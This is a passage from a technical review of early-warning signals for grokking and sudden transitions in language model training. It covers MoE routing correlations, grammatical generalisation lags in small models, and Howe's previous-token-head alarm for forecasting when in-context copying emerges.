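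Across checkpoints in the four domains, the correlation with test accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 for edit distance and from 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. Training and validation loss correlated with it much more weakly. Edit distance and consistency are useful for monitoring because they can be measured without test questions.

But the correlations don't show that routing predicts generalisation. Li and colleagues compared routing and accuracy at the same checkpoints, and only after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during this period will correlate strongly, whether or not one changes first. There were also very few data points. The rank correlations for mathematics, ±0.9487, are what four checkpoints with a single tie would give, and those for the other domains fit four to six checkpoints. A forecast would have to use routing at one checkpoint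 to predict accuracy at a later one, ideally in another training run.

Their theoretical argument doesn't determine the timing either. It bounds the error of a one-layer model with a fixed router, whereas the signal in OLMoE is a change in routing during training.

### Grammar in small language models

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the OLMoE study for fine-tuning before every test, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the improvement. They also criticise it for using the training loss to determine when memorisation occurred without a comparable set of unseen examples.

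Muckatira and colleagues' alternative uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They extracted the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", and checked whether either version occurred in the training text. They then measured the lag between the model reaching 80% accuracy on pairs where one had occurred and reaching 80% on the other pairs.

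Models with 60 million parameters showed a lag of 100 to 900 steps for five grammatical phenomena, in runs of 2,000 steps with up to three usable seeds. The main analysis excluded a sixth phenomenon, which had no lag. For the other five, random splits of the same size rarely produced lags as long.

This is weaker than grokking in the usual sense. The models had reached only 80% on the exposed pairs, and the overall training loss was still falling. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had passed the threshold. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, so the model may learn them sooner, and the random splits don't control for this.

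Muckatira and colleagues subtracted a language model's internal representation of each ungrammatical sentence from that of its grammatical partner and computed the effective rank of the differences. This rank was higher after generalisation than early in training, whereas in modular addition the rank of the weights and activations falls. The two ranks describe different objects, but an alarm triggered by falling rank may be set for the wrong direction of change in a language model.

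### Forecasting in-context copying

The clearest successful forecasts in language models concern another transition. If a text contains "blue lamp" and later "blue" again, a model can predict "lamp" by copying from the earlier passage. Small transformers acquire this ability quite suddenly, and researchers know how it works:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token just before the current one. This lets the model record, for each token, which token preceded it.
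2. An induction head in a later layer uses this record to find what followed the current token earlier in the text, and copies it.

An induction head needs a previous-token head, so the formation of a previous-token head can signal that an induction head will follow. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same configuration but different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. The alarm went off when a model's previous-token attention score reached 0.10. The event it was meant to predict was copying reducing the loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

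Alarm time and event time had a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event, compared with 50 steps for the training-loss rule described earlier. Howe used 15 seeds to calibrate an interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the event in all 15 remaining seeds. Since the events were spread over 1,750 steps, the alarm gave information about when the event would occur in individual seeds, which few grokking signals have done.

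Howe then fixed each rule before testing it on new configurations:

| Change | Predicted time of the event | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| wider network and less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| new artificial language | the same | 9 of 10 |
| new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last rule differs because halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the event, so a ratio works better than a fixed number of steps. The ratio rule is also much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from about step 6,100 to 7,500, almost as wide as the whole spread between the original 30 seeds.

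Howe also built a language to make the alarm fail. The previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not the model can learn to copy. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the alarm went off every time. Also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms. In ten runs that did learn to copy, this combined alarm ranked the seeds perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

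Howe found no false alarms in 33 runs designed to fail, using the right version of the alarm for each language. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

These experiments are not evidence about the grokking delay itself, because the models do not first fit a fixed training set and generalise only later. The approach could carry over wherever researchers know the mechanism and can measure a part of it that forms first. The mechanism is known for modular addition, but the early signs found there mostly track the growth of the final structure, not a separate component that the rest requires. The time of circuit synchronisation also hardly predicted T_grok across seeds. For grokking on MNIST or IMDb, nobody has described a mechanism in comparable detail.

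### Obstacles in large models

One-pass training has no clearly defined T_mem, which the norm formulas need as their starting point. In OLMoE, T_mem can be identified only for groups of texts and only in hindsight. Repeating the training data might make it clearer. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a study of data reuse in language models, describes performance that declines after an initial peak and then rises again. It tentatively compares the second rise to grokking and raises the connection as a question for further work.

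A large model also learns many skills at different times. Muckatira and colleagues found that the training loss fell smoothly while performance on each grammatical phenomenon improved at its own checkpoint. A single number for the whole network, such as the loss or the weight norm, can't be used to predict when the model will learn each skill. Howe's alarm avoids this problem by measuring a component that one skill needs, but most abilities developers care about have no known precursor.

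Developers of large models can't calibrate an alarm on repeated runs, because a company usually trains its largest model once. Howe needed 15 seeds to set the first interval and, to check for false alarms, further runs designed to fail. Published checkpoints don't replace these runs. In Pythia, a family of open language models, all five series that Howe examined acquired copying at about 2.1 billion tokens, with only one run per configuration. In the first two generations of OLMo, another open family, the previous-token head also appeared before copying. But for the second generation, Howe's two relevant checkpoints were at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens, too far apart to measure the lead.

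Howe suggests training models that can't acquire the ability, either by removing the relevant data or by changing the architecture. This is possible in principle at any scale, but would take less compute with smaller models. Howe's calibration runs all used small networks, so we don't know whether an alarm calibrated on small models gives the right lead time in a much larger one.
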